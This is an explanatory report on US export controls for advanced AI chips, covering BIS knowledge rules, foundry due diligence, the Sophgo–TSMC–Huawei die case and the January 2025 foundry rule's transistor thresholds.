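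BIS can look up whether the designer obtained a licence, but a foundry can't. In the guidance, BIS says only that the design or production of these chips probably involved a violation "unless such authorization was obtained", not that it searched its records and found no licence. For most chips, it is still reasonable to infer that no licence exists, because BIS has presumed denial for many of the transactions that would need one.

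### What counts as knowledge?

The EAR definition of "knowledge" covers more than certainty. It includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, in the 1996 text that Carlson and Huneke quote in *How Not to Stand Out Like a Sore Thumb (Part 2)*. BIS can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning the facts. BIS proposed amending the definition in 2004, but the version in force twenty years later had the same core wording.

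US law against bribing foreign officials has used the same test since 1988, and Carlson and Huneke expect BIS to apply it as prosecutors have in bribery cases. In one such case, the evidence against a defendant included general knowledge that corruption was pervasive in a former Soviet state, press reports about the defendant's business partner, and the shell companies the defendant had put between the two of them.

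A foundry similarly knows general facts, such as that Chinese designers commonly use US software. Those facts become more serious when the foundry also learns something about a particular customer, for instance that its chips have turned up in a military computer or that its order comes through an intermediary with no obvious role.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter has no duty to verify what a customer says unless there are warning signs or the Export Administration Regulations expressly require it. When there are warning signs, the exporter has "a duty to check out the suspicious circumstances". If its checks don't resolve the concern, it should refrain from the transaction or give BIS the relevant information and wait.

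This guidance is printed with the regulations, but BIS states that it doesn't change or interpret them. It is also written mainly for exporters, and a foundry receiving a file from China isn't exporting it. But the foundry becomes an exporter when it ships the chips, and a company that ignored the guidance would struggle to show that it hadn't deliberately avoided the facts.

If a supplier tells its sales staff not to ask awkward questions, BIS calls this self-blinding and would usually count it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also treat what one employee knows as the company's knowledge. At Cadence, for example, some employees knew who the customer really was while others were still trying to find out.

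Some export violations require no knowledge. Thea Kendler, a former BIS assistant secretary, pointed out that BIS has "strict liability penalties", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official*. A foundry that ships a controlled chip without a required licence may therefore be liable even if it acted in good faith. Knowledge is part of the GP10 prohibition, however. A foundry that asked for a licence, received a convincing forgery and had no reason to doubt it would have a good defence under GP10, but might still be liable for its own shipment of the chips.

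### What the Ascend presumption proves

The May 2025 guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples of chips that BIS presumes to be under GP10 restrictions. BIS reasons that Chinese-designed chips above the 3A090 thresholds are probably subject to the EAR, and that a listed company may also have been involved. It concludes that someone very likely needed a licence at some point in the design or production.

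That argument is strong for the Ascend chips, because Huawei is a Footnote 1 company and the 910C is far above the 3A090 thresholds in any case. BIS would also know if it had licensed the chips' production.

The argument is weaker for an accelerator from an unlisted Chinese start-up, because it then depends on what Chinese designers generally do. A buyer might reasonably put the chance that the chip is subject to the EAR at 90%, the chance that it then needed a licence at 90%, and the chance that nobody obtained that licence at 90%. The chance of a violation would be:

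0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

These invented figures illustrate how a conclusion that depends on three likely steps can be less likely than any one of them. The EAR doesn't specify whether 73% is a "high probability". For an Ascend chip, each figure should be much closer to 100%.

The guidance also gives no clear procedure for a chip that is not subject to the EAR. A manufacturer that used no US software, technology or equipment derived from them might not need BIS authorisation, but buyers are still supposed to confirm that an authorisation exists. The manufacturer would instead have to prove how it made the chip, and few chipmakers would be willing or able to do that in detail.

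Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, thinks BIS has nevertheless "effectively ensured" that buyers meet GP10's knowledge requirement. He compares the guidance to BIS's list, first published in March 2022, of aircraft that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of US controls. Anyone who then refuelled or repaired a listed aircraft could hardly claim not to know about the problem. Before that, BIS had typically applied GP10 when a company disclosed its own unlawful exports.

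The comparison is helpful, but the aircraft list rested on better evidence because BIS had identified individual aircraft and their flights. The chip guidance names three models and otherwise describes a category, without identifying the software or machines used to make any particular chip. The guidance gives a buyer good reason to ask questions, and for an Ascend chip it may be enough by itself to establish knowledge. For an unnamed chip, BIS would have a stronger case if it could also show that the buyer had ignored something specific.

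Within days, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it described the guidance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported the original announcement on 13 May, which said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) recorded a revised press release three days later, in which BIS said it was "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Ascend models. The Japan Times also noted the change when it reported Beijing's objections.

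The revised wording is more accurate, because using an Ascend chip violates GP10 only if all the conditions hold, including knowledge. It also matches the guidance, in which BIS writes that such use "risks violating" the controls. China's commerce ministry said the substance hadn't changed, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). This was largely right, because the presumption stayed in place and a company deciding whether to buy Ascend chips faced much the same legal risk as before.

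The one concession is that BIS says it won't pursue companies that obtain a controlled Chinese chip solely to analyse or evaluate that individual chip's technical capabilities, for example through destructive testing. A laboratory could therefore buy an Ascend 910C and take it apart, but a cloud company that tested one and then put it into service would lose the protection. This is a promise about enforcement rather than a licence, and it mentions only the party that obtains the chip, so it doesn't clearly protect the seller. It also doesn't cover a foundry that wants to inspect a customer's design files.

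### A foundry receives an order from Shanghai

The Shanghai company from the earlier examples asks a Taiwanese foundry for a price. It says the chip is for video cameras and performs 90 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length gives the total processing performance (TPP):

90 × 16 = 1,440

This is below the 3A090 thresholds for processors. However, the company also wants a 600 mm² die with connections for high-bandwidth memory, which makes little sense for a camera. The foundry asks why, and the company sends a corrected data sheet with 400 trillion operations per second:

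400 × 16 = 6,400

The chip is now well above the 4,800 threshold, and its design files are controlled technology. The correction might be innocent, but the foundry should find out why the original description was so far off. Since 2023, BIS has also listed certain chips with high-bandwidth memory and a high transistor count as a warning sign for foundries.

The foundry should settle all this before it accepts any design files. If it opens an upload account and tells the designer to send an unlicensed layout, it may be soliciting or inducing a violation, which the enforcement rules also prohibit.

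#### Who owns the design?

The foundry can easily tell that the company is headquartered in Shanghai, but it still has to ask who owns the company, who developed the layout and who will receive the chips. If a design-services firm in Singapore placed the order, the foundry could not answer any of these questions from the firm's address.

The foundry should also check the names against the Entity List. The Footnote 1 rules could apply to chips for Huawei even if the camera story had been true and the TPP had been 1,440. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) calls thorough checks on ownership and control essential. For a private Chinese company, this may mean getting shareholder records and asking about investors, because a corporate website rarely shows who controls the company.

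#### Is there a licence?

The foundry then asks which EDA software the company used. If the company used a US program, the foundry asks for a copy of the BIS licence for export from China. The licence number alone isn't enough, because the foundry needs to check that the licence names the right companies, covers this technology and is still valid, and that the order meets any conditions.

The designer may reply that it doesn't need a licence because Taiwan is in Country Group A:6. That may be right on a literal reading of the regulation, and if it is, there is no violation of this requirement for the foundry to know about. But BIS said in its May 2025 guidance that there was a high probability that design files leaving China needed a licence, and it made no exception for Taiwan.

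If the foundry relied on the regulation's wording without asking BIS, and BIS later disagreed, the foundry could argue that it had no knowledge of a violation. The argument is reasonable, but the foundry would have to make it after BIS had opened a case.

#### What does the model certificate add?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) provides a model certificate, the *Model Certification for Purposes of the FDP Rule*, for companies that aren't sure whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR. In the 2022 preamble, BIS recommended it as a possible proof of "ultimate end use". But in the certificate as it stood in August 2026, a company official instead states that the item is subject to the EAR if later transactions come within one or more of the foreign direct product rules.

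A Shanghai designer that signed the standard text would therefore be telling the foundry that US law may cover the designer's layout, but not that BIS had licensed the export or who would end up with the chips. A foundry that files the signed certificate without checking further knows it may have a problem and has not resolved it.

BIS allows companies to add to the certificate, so the foundry could make it much more useful by asking the official who signs it to state the chip's TPP, the EDA software, the developer's ultimate parent, the final customer and the licence number. The official must have specific authority to certify the document and certifies it to the best of his or her knowledge. The foundry must keep any certificate it relies on.

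The certificate is optional, and BIS warns that it doesn't replace a company's own checks. It is mainly useful as evidence. If the foundry asked precise questions and got precise answers, it can more easily show that it didn't ignore warning signs.

#### When should the foundry refuse?

The foundry in the camera story has already seen one warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists others it might notice, such as a customer that has little business background or is reluctant to discuss what the product is for. None of these signs proves a violation. Any start-up has little business background, and many designers keep their customers' names secret for commercial reasons.

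If the designer explains the discrepancy, identifies its customer and produces a valid licence, the foundry can accept the files. It still needs to check the rules for making and shipping the finished chips, since a licence for the layout doesn't cover those steps. The foundry should refuse the files if the designer has no licence and BIS hasn't confirmed that it doesn't need one, or if the designer promises to send the licence after tape-out.

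A foundry that refuses the work doesn't have to report the designer. BIS says anyone who learns of a possible violation "may" notify its enforcement office. If the foundry has already used unlicensed files, disclosing this can reduce a penalty, and deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant apparent violation can increase it.

Expectations of foreign suppliers have risen since the 2022 advice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in its November 2026 rule that foreign foundries, data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers' ownership to comply with a new data-centre control. According to National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, and if a data centre doesn't provide enough information, that is a warning sign the exporter must resolve. This is much firmer than the "should consider"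 of the 2022 advice, but the new control covers who gets computing power and doesn't make the earlier advice on design files binding.

### What suppliers can say in their defence

Guidance isn't law, so BIS can't create a violation by publishing a warning. In an enforcement case, it would need to show that the item was subject to the EAR, that someone had broken the rules and that the foundry had the necessary knowledge. A criminal case would also require proof that the foundry acted wilfully.

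But guidance can change what a company knows. A foundry that read BIS's warning, received a suspicious order and asked nothing would have trouble claiming it was unaware of the risk. It is somewhat circular for an agency to announce a high probability and then cite the announcement as proof that everyone was aware of one. That is harmless if BIS has good evidence for the announcement, as it seems to have for Huawei. If BIS lacks that evidence, a company could challenge the inference, though Carlson and Huneke warn that the company would probably have to go through a long and expensive investigation first.

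Another complaint is that licences aren't public. A foundry can't check a licence against a BIS database, and US confidentiality rules may prevent BIS from confirming to a stranger that it is genuine. The designer holds the licence and wants the chips, so the foundry can require a full copy and ask the designer to join it in contacting BIS if anything is unclear. This is slow, but an advanced chip takes months to manufacture anyway, and the foundry has a good deal of bargaining power. The approach works much less well for a company that buys chips from a distributor and has never dealt with the designer.

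The designer may also lie to the foundry. The foundry may rely on what a customer tells it when there are no warning signs, so the designer is primarily responsible for a convincing lie. The enforcement rules prohibit false statements to the US government, whether made directly or "indirectly through any other person". That would cover a false certificate that the foundry passes on to BIS, but less clearly one that stays in the foundry's own files. The prohibition also may not deter a company in Shanghai that has no US business. A foundry therefore can't rely on a signed certificate alone, and still needs to notice if a supposed camera chip has the layout of a data-centre accelerator.

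Companies further down the supply chain can most plausibly say they didn't know about a violation. A firm that rents computing power may not know which chips it is using, let alone who sent their design files to whom. Export Compliance Daily reports that Kendler thought it could be "really challenging" for companies to tell whether their systems contained such chips. Aiysha Hussain, a former BIS adviser, said some were struggling to find out. GP10 gives them some protection, because a company that doesn't know about a violation, and hasn't avoided finding out, doesn't meet the knowledge requirement.

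That protection can end after the purchase, because GP10 covers using an item as well as buying it. A company that bought an accelerator without knowing how it was made could break the rule by continuing to run it after finding out. The company could ask BIS for permission to keep using it.

Component makers may be at risk even if they never handle the chip. Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials told industry groups they would apply GP10 to a company that supplied any item for a third party to build into a server with a controlled Chinese chip. On that view, a Malaysian company could risk a violation by selling heat sinks to a server maker that uses Ascend processors. The officials also said that a software update counts as servicing the chip if it supports the chip's use.

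Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, and with good reason. GP10 prohibits dealing with the item connected to the violation, but the heat-sink maker is dealing with its own part, not the chip. The software case is closer to what GP10 covers, since an update can change how the chip itself works. BIS gave these views orally, and Lichtenbaum urged it to publish them with its legal reasoning. A component maker that knows its parts will go into Ascend servers should still ask for advice before shipping, because it may not want to test its argument against BIS's view, even if the argument is good.

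## How did TSMC-made chips end up in Huawei processors?

Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered a die from TSMC that matched the one inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor. US rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei without a licence since 2020. Sophgo denies doing any business with Huawei, and nobody has published the contracts or emails that would show how the order came about. The physical evidence is much stronger, because analysts have found TSMC dies in two Ascend models. Estimates of how many dies TSMC made range from just over two million to nearly three million.

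### From the 2020 cutoff to the 2025 teardown

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips in Taiwan until BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule the following year. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC*, TSMC needed a licence to ship Huawei any chips after 15 September 2020. Before then, TSMC had lawfully made the original Ascend 910.

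Huawei turned to SMIC, the Chinese foundry, which struggled to make dies this large. TRT World's *The secret supply chain* reports that only about 20% of the AI chips SMIC made worked as intended, so Huawei had a strong reason to want dies from TSMC.

Sophgo would have looked like an ordinary customer. It designed AI chips, and TRT World reports that its co-founder Micree Zhan also co-founded Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines that had bought large numbers of chips from TSMC. John Moolenaar, chair of the House Select Committee on China, says Huawei made its purchases through Sophgo in 2023 and 2024, in a letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

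In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC die in an Ascend 910B. It told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The Taipei Times (2025) reported that TSMC stopped shipping to the customer involved at about the same time. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, a Reuters story from April 2025, identifies that customer as Sophgo.

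In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were made on a 7-nanometre or more advanced process and could be used for AI. The order affected Chinese designers with no connection to Huawei. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and BIS issued the foundry due diligence rule.

TechInsights later took apart several samples of the newer Ascend 910C and again found TSMC dies, along with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* adds that the Korean parts were HBM2E, an older type of high-bandwidth memory, and that Huawei seemed to be using up a stockpile.

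The 2025 finding is therefore not evidence that TSMC resumed shipments after October 2024. The memory also doesn't prove that Samsung or SK Hynix broke the rules, because BIS announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory only in December 2024. Before that, a Chinese company could often buy it without a licence, provided the seller didn't know it was for Huawei.

### What can a teardown prove?

To find out who made a die, analysts dissolve or grind away the package, photograph the bare silicon and cut through it to measure the structures under an electron microscope. They compare the measurements with those of chips whose maker they already know. Transistor spacing, metal layer thickness and the size of the built-in memory cells differ between foundries, even when both call their process "7-nanometre". Memory chips are easier to identify because their manufacturers usually mark the dies.

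The photographs also show how the designer arranged the chip's main blocks, so analysts can tell whether two dies share a design, but not who ordered them. The link to Sophgo comes from two unnamed people who told Reuters that the chip TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B. Someone presumably established the match by comparing the Huawei die with TSMC's files or with another die from Sophgo's order.

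It is also hard to tell when a die was made. A marking on the package may show when a company assembled the processor, but the die could have sat in storage for years before that. When the first reports appeared, Tom's Hardware suggested that TSMC might have made the dies before the 2020 cutoff. The match with Sophgo's order makes this unlikely, at least for the dies that order covers.

Huawei couldn't have used an ordinary Sophgo chip in an Ascend processor, because the die has to run Huawei's software and fit Huawei's package. If the match is right, Sophgo must have sent TSMC a design that came from Huawei or was made for it. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. The Reuters story in Claims Journal reports only the match. The handover from Huawei is a strong inference, but no public document confirms it.

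None of this shows what TSMC knew. Two publications from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describe the events differently. Its report on DeepSeek and Huawei, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, states that TSMC made the chips for Huawei shell companies and shipped them "in violation of U.S. export controls". *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that Huawei used shell companies to "trick" TSMC. Both could be true, since a company can break some export rules without knowing it.

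### How many dies did TSMC make?

CSIS published the first figure in early 2025. Government officials had told it that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now had all of them. In April, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. In September, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put the number Huawei received at more than 2.9 million.

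CSIS repeated what officials said, and neither of the higher figures came with a published calculation. The two higher figures are close enough that they may share a source, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

The possible fine offers a rough check. Reuters' sources said it could exceed $1 billion because the maximum is twice the value of the unlawful transactions, which implies sales of at least $500 million. Suppose each die measured 600 mm² and 70% of them worked. About 90 such dies fit on a standard wafer, so each wafer would yield 63 good ones:

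2,900,000 ÷ 63 ≈ 46,000 wafers

$500 million ÷ 46,000 ≈ $10,900 per wafer

Analysts commonly put the price of a 7-nanometre TSMC wafer at around $10,000, so the reported fine is fairly consistent with the higher estimate. But the die size and yield are assumptions, and two million dies wouldn't imply an absurd price either.

The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. If Huawei had put every die into a 910C, it could have made:

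2,000,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000,000 processors

2,900,000 ÷ 2 = 1,450,000 processors

These are upper limits, because some dies fail when the packaging firm joins them to each other and to the memory. TrendForce, citing CSIS's industry sources, reports that about 75% of 910C processors "have completed" advanced packaging. The wording is ambiguous, but if 75% is the share of processors that work after packaging, 2.9 million dies would make about 1.09 million processors.

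Huawei didn't use all the dies this way. Patel and colleagues estimate that it shipped 507,000 Ascend processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those processors would have needed about 2.0 to 2.2 million working dies, some of which SMIC made. A stock of 2.9 million would therefore have lasted beyond 2025. In September 2025, the same analysts expected it to run out within nine months.

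They also estimate that China had obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. That would have been enough for all the TSMC dies. By the same estimate, Samsung alone supplied 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the memory controls and the deadline for complying with them.

By TPP, 2.9 million of these dies would equal about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, although they would perform less well in real software. If the estimates are even roughly right, this one customer relationship gave Huawei more computing power than any publicly known chip-smuggling case from the same years involved.

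### Which transfers needed a US licence?

The route from Huawei to TSMC and back probably involved four transfers, two of design files and two of finished dies:

| Transfer | Did it need a US licence? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Design files from Huawei to Sophgo | Very probably | Whether this handover took place |
| Design files from Sophgo to TSMC | Very probably | Whether Sophgo knew the chip was for Huawei; if not, when it sent the files |
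| Dies from TSMC to Sophgo | Very probably | What TSMC knew about the chip and the customer |
| Dies from Sophgo to Huawei | Yes | Whether Sophgo or another company made the delivery |

BIS would have had little reason to investigate TSMC if it had licensed the shipments.

If Huawei's engineers drew the layout with US software, the Footnote 1 rule would bring the layout under US law. Passing it to Sophgo could then have required a licence as an in-country transfer.

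Sending the files to Taiwan is the kind of transfer that needs a licence for export from China, whether Huawei or Sophgo drew the layout. But the requirement wouldn't cover files that Sophgo sent before 21 October 2022. Until November 2023, it also depended on the speed of the chip's connections to other chips, and no public account gives that speed for Sophgo's order. The later wording may exempt files going to Taiwan. Even if this requirement didn't apply, Sophgo would have needed a licence under the Footnote 1 rule if it knew the chip was for Huawei.

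A designer normally sends the complete layout once, perhaps with a few corrections, and the foundry can use the same masks for every wafer. One unlicensed file transfer could therefore lead to nearly three million dies. If TSMC had asked for the BIS licence before accepting the layout, as BIS had advised foundries to consider doing, Sophgo would have had to show one, forge one or argue that it didn't need one. Neither company has said publicly whether TSMC asked.

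TSMC's own legal exposure comes mainly from shipping the dies, which could have required a licence on two grounds. If the die was a controlled advanced chip, TSMC needed a licence to send it to any customer in China, so BIS wouldn't have to prove that TSMC suspected Huawei's involvement. Heim relied on this ground when he told Reuters that TSMC should not have made such a design for a company headquartered in China. The other ground is that the dies were for Huawei, which would require BIS to prove knowledge, as it would for a breach of General Prohibition 10.

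### What could TSMC have noticed?

TSMC had the chip's layout. An accelerator of this class has large blocks of repeated arithmetic circuits and several wide connections for high-bandwidth memory, which an experienced engineer would recognise without reconstructing the whole design. These features would show that the chip was probably meant for a data centre. They wouldn't give its exact TPP, which also depends on clock speed, but asking Sophgo for the clock speed and the number of arithmetic units would have resolved most of the remaining uncertainty.

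TSMC had also manufactured the Ascend 910 before the cutoff. If the new design reused parts of the old one, comparing the two layouts might have revealed the overlap. But foundries keep customers' designs strictly apart, and engineers working on Sophgo's order may have had no access to Huawei's old files. It isn't publicly known how similar the layouts were.

The size of the order is a more obvious sign. By the rough calculation above, Sophgo bought tens of thousands of wafers at a time when hardly any Chinese designer except Huawei was selling accelerators in such numbers. TSMC could have asked who was buying the finished products and which company was packaging them. But $500 million over two years is well under 1% of TSMC's revenue, and TSMC (2026) reports having hundreds of customers, so its senior managers may not have paid much attention to the order, large as it was for Sophgo.

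In the same report, TSMC argues that its place in the supply chain limits what it can know about a chip's final use. This is a fair point about end users, because TSMC-made chips routinely go into other companies' products and a foundry can't open every device to check. The Taipei Times gives the example of Qualcomm and MediaTek, which have TSMC make mobile chips that then go into Xiaomi phones.

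TSMC also writes that export controls often depend on features that foundries "may not be able to verify independently". This argument is less persuasive for a large AI die, because TSMC had enough information to see that the die's performance mattered, even if it could not calculate the exact figure.

### What do the three companies say?

A TSMC spokesperson told Reuters that the company had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department. In its annual report, TSMC says it told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". "Diverted" suggests that the chip was meant for somebody else, which TSMC may have believed. But if the design came from Huawei, Sophgo intended the dies to go to Huawei.

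Sophgo's denial is broader. According to TechPowerUp, the company said it had never had "any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had given TSMC a detailed investigation report. It hasn't publicly explained how a die matching its order got into a Huawei processor. Another company could have acted as an intermediary, and Sophgo might not have known whose design it was handling. In that case, Sophgo would have placed an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing where the design came from or who would use the chip.

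Huawei has also denied working with TSMC in recent years, Tom's Hardware reported in 2024. The denial is compatible with the teardowns if an intermediary placed the orders. Moolenaar calls Sophgo Huawei's "front company", which would mean Sophgo knowingly acted for Huawei. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List because it considered the company a security concern, but an agency can list a company without proving in court what it did.

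### Was Singapore a second route?

According to press reports in January 2025, TSMC stopped working with PowerAIR, a little-known Singapore company, after a review of its customers raised concerns about a possible breach of US export controls. The reports linked the review to the search for other ways Huawei might have obtained TSMC chips.

The design data may have reached TSMC through a third country. If a Chinese company gave PowerAIR a layout and PowerAIR sent it on to Taiwan, TSMC would have seen a Singaporean customer and a file arriving from Singapore. The transfer from China to Singapore could have needed a Chinese export licence, but TSMC would not have seen that transfer directly.

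There is much less public evidence linking PowerAIR to Huawei than there is for Sophgo. No published teardown has matched a PowerAIR order to a Huawei product, and TSMC's decision to drop PowerAIR as a customer shows only that it considered the risk too high. TSMC may have been especially cautious because it had reported the Sophgo problem only about three months earlier.

Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in September 2025. They write that TSMC was making Huawei's network switches and had also made its data-centre CPU on a 5-nanometre process. They don't name the shell companies or publish orders, so this is an undocumented allegation by well-informed analysts. If they are right, checking AI performance alone would not be enough. A switch or a general-purpose CPU can fall below the 3A090 thresholds, and TSMC would then need a licence only because the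 customer was really Huawei.

### The US investigation at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, the US government had not publicly charged TSMC, announced a settlement or closed the investigation. In its annual report, published early that year, TSMC said it was still answering the authorities' requests for information. It listed only one material legal proceeding, a patent dispute.

Before BIS penalises a company, it usually sends a proposed charging letter that lists the alleged violations and gives a formula for the fine. The company then has 30 days to respond. These letters aren't normally public, so TSMC could have received one. But because TSMC is a listed company, it would probably have to tell investors about a proposed fine of $1 billion.

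That figure is an estimate of the legal maximum, and settlements are often much lower. In 2023 Seagate, a US maker of hard drives, agreed to pay $300 million for shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives, or about 27% of their value. The same percentage of $500 million would be:

0.27 × $500 million = $135 million

In its defence, TSMC reported the problem itself and stopped the shipments, though only after TechInsights had found the die. But in March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic increase" in enforcement and fines. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, called the reports of TSMC chips going to Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing.

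It isn't clear why the case has taken so long. To prove who supplied the design, investigators would need records and witnesses from Sophgo and Huawei, and neither company has much reason to help. The US government was also negotiating with Taiwan over tariffs and with TSMC over new US factories, which may have made a large fine less attractive, though nobody has shown that this delayed the investigation. BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a case, so it could still act on shipments from 2023 and 2024.

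BIS tightened the foundry rule in November 2026. TSMC then reportedly held back some shipments while it checked whether they complied, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026).

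## What must foundries and packaging firms now prove about their customers' designs?

Foundries and packaging firms that ship a logic chip made on an advanced process must treat it as a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS introduced this presumption in its foundry due diligence rule in January 2025, three months after analysts found a TSMC die in a Huawei processor. Depending on the customer, a company can overcome the presumption with the designer's performance figures or with a count of the chip's transistors. Since 19 November 2026, a transistor count no longer overcomes it for chips from designers in China and many other countries.

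### Which chips does the rule cover?

From 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) initially expected foundries to treat any product with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. BIS (2025) then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

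BIS understood that foundries couldn't always determine a chip's performance from its design files, because some contracts could forbid them to analyse the files and performance is hard to judge from a layout anyway. It therefore chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count, which are easier to check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and it can work out the transistor count with the packaging firm.

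The rule covers logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer instead of lying flat. Many phone and car processors qualify, as do nearly all modern AI accelerators. When a foundry or packaging firm exports, reexports or transfers such a chip, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Without the presumption about data centres, a chip with a TPP below 4,800 would fall outside the entry.

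The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging firms, so a distributor classifies the same chip in the ordinary way. Because it covers the chip leaving the foundry and not the design files coming in, a foundry that overcomes the presumption still has to consider whether the files needed a licence for export from China.

### How can a company overcome the presumption?

The simplest way to overcome the presumption is to have a customer that BIS has approved. The rule came with a list of 33 approved designers, most of them American, including Nvidia, Apple and Qualcomm. If one of them provides a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a thresholds, the presumption no longer applies. Other companies can apply to join the list unless they or their ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Applicants must describe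 their ownership and any ties to governments or armed forces, and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

A designer that isn't on the list can count as "authorised", and its data sheet then has the same effect. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies and members of international export control regimes. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also agree to give information to the foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

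The foundry reports every quarter on the controlled or presumed-controlled chips it makes for authorised designers, naming each product and the quantity sold. The first report was due on 31 May 2025. The foundry submits a vetting form with the report, containing 21 yes-or-no questions such as whether the designer lacks a website, shares an address with a military facility or has ordered more chips than a company of its size would need. A "yes" is a warning sign that the foundry must resolve before proceeding.

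Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept it only by applying for approval, and then only for 180 days. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026, partly to give the agency more time to process applications. The January 2025 text counts the 180 days from the day a company applies. Read literally, that means a company that applied on 1 July 2026 would lose its status at the end of the year, while one that waited until 31 December would keep it until late June 2027. The agency presumably didn't mean to penalise early applicants.

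The remaining two routes depend on the number of transistors in the finished package. If the foundry packages the die itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, it can attest that the count is below the limit. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging firms can package the chip and make the same attestation. The approved firms include Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. JCET, China's largest packaging firm, isn't on the list and can't join it.

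The limit depends on the year of the shipment and on whether the package contains HBM:

| Shipment completed in | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | Unclear, probably 35 billion |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The January 2025 wording leaves 2028 unclear because it applies the 35 billion limit to shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit to those from 2029 onward.

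The company can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. This usually gives too high a figure, because no real design fills every part of the die so tightly, so a result below the limit is enough to show that the count is under it. In a close case, the company can run design-checking software on the layout file to estimate the number of transistors drawn. With either method, it adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package.

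### Two designs from Shanghai

Suppose the Shanghai company from the earlier examples ordered two chips from a Taiwanese foundry in mid-2026, on a process that fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre. One is a camera chip with an area of 250 mm²:

250 × 90 million = 22.5 billion transistors

The transistor count is below 30 billion, so the foundry overcomes the presumption if it packages the chip in Taiwan and attests to the count. It must still screen the customer against the Entity List and look into any warning signs.

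The company says its other chip is also for cameras, but this one has an area of 600 mm²:

600 × 90 million = 54 billion transistors

Counting the transistors in the layout might lower the figure somewhat, but probably not to below 30 billion. The company's data sheet gives a TPP of 1,440, which is under every 3A090 threshold, but the foundry cannot rely on the designer's figures because a Chinese designer is neither approved nor authorised. The foundry must therefore treat the chip as a 3A090.a data-centre chip and obtain a licence before shipping it to China, even if the data sheet is accurate. If Nvidia had ordered the same die with the same data sheet, the foundry could have accepted the figures.

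For a 350 mm² die, the quick method gives 31.5 billion transistors, slightly over the limit. If the layout file shows only 24 billion, the foundry can attest to that figure instead.

### How does this differ from asking for a licence?

A foundry that follows BIS's 2022 advice and asks the designer for the licence for export from China relies on a document the designer could forge. Under the January 2025 rule, the chip stays controlled until somebody BIS trusts shows otherwise, so a designer gains nothing by lying or refusing to answer. The foundry can measure the die itself, it knows its own process, and the lists of approved companies are public.

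Sophgo is the Chinese company whose order from TSMC matched a Huawei die. Under this test, if Sophgo's die had the 600 mm² area assumed in the previous section, TSMC would have needed a licence regardless of what Sophgo said about the chip or its buyers.

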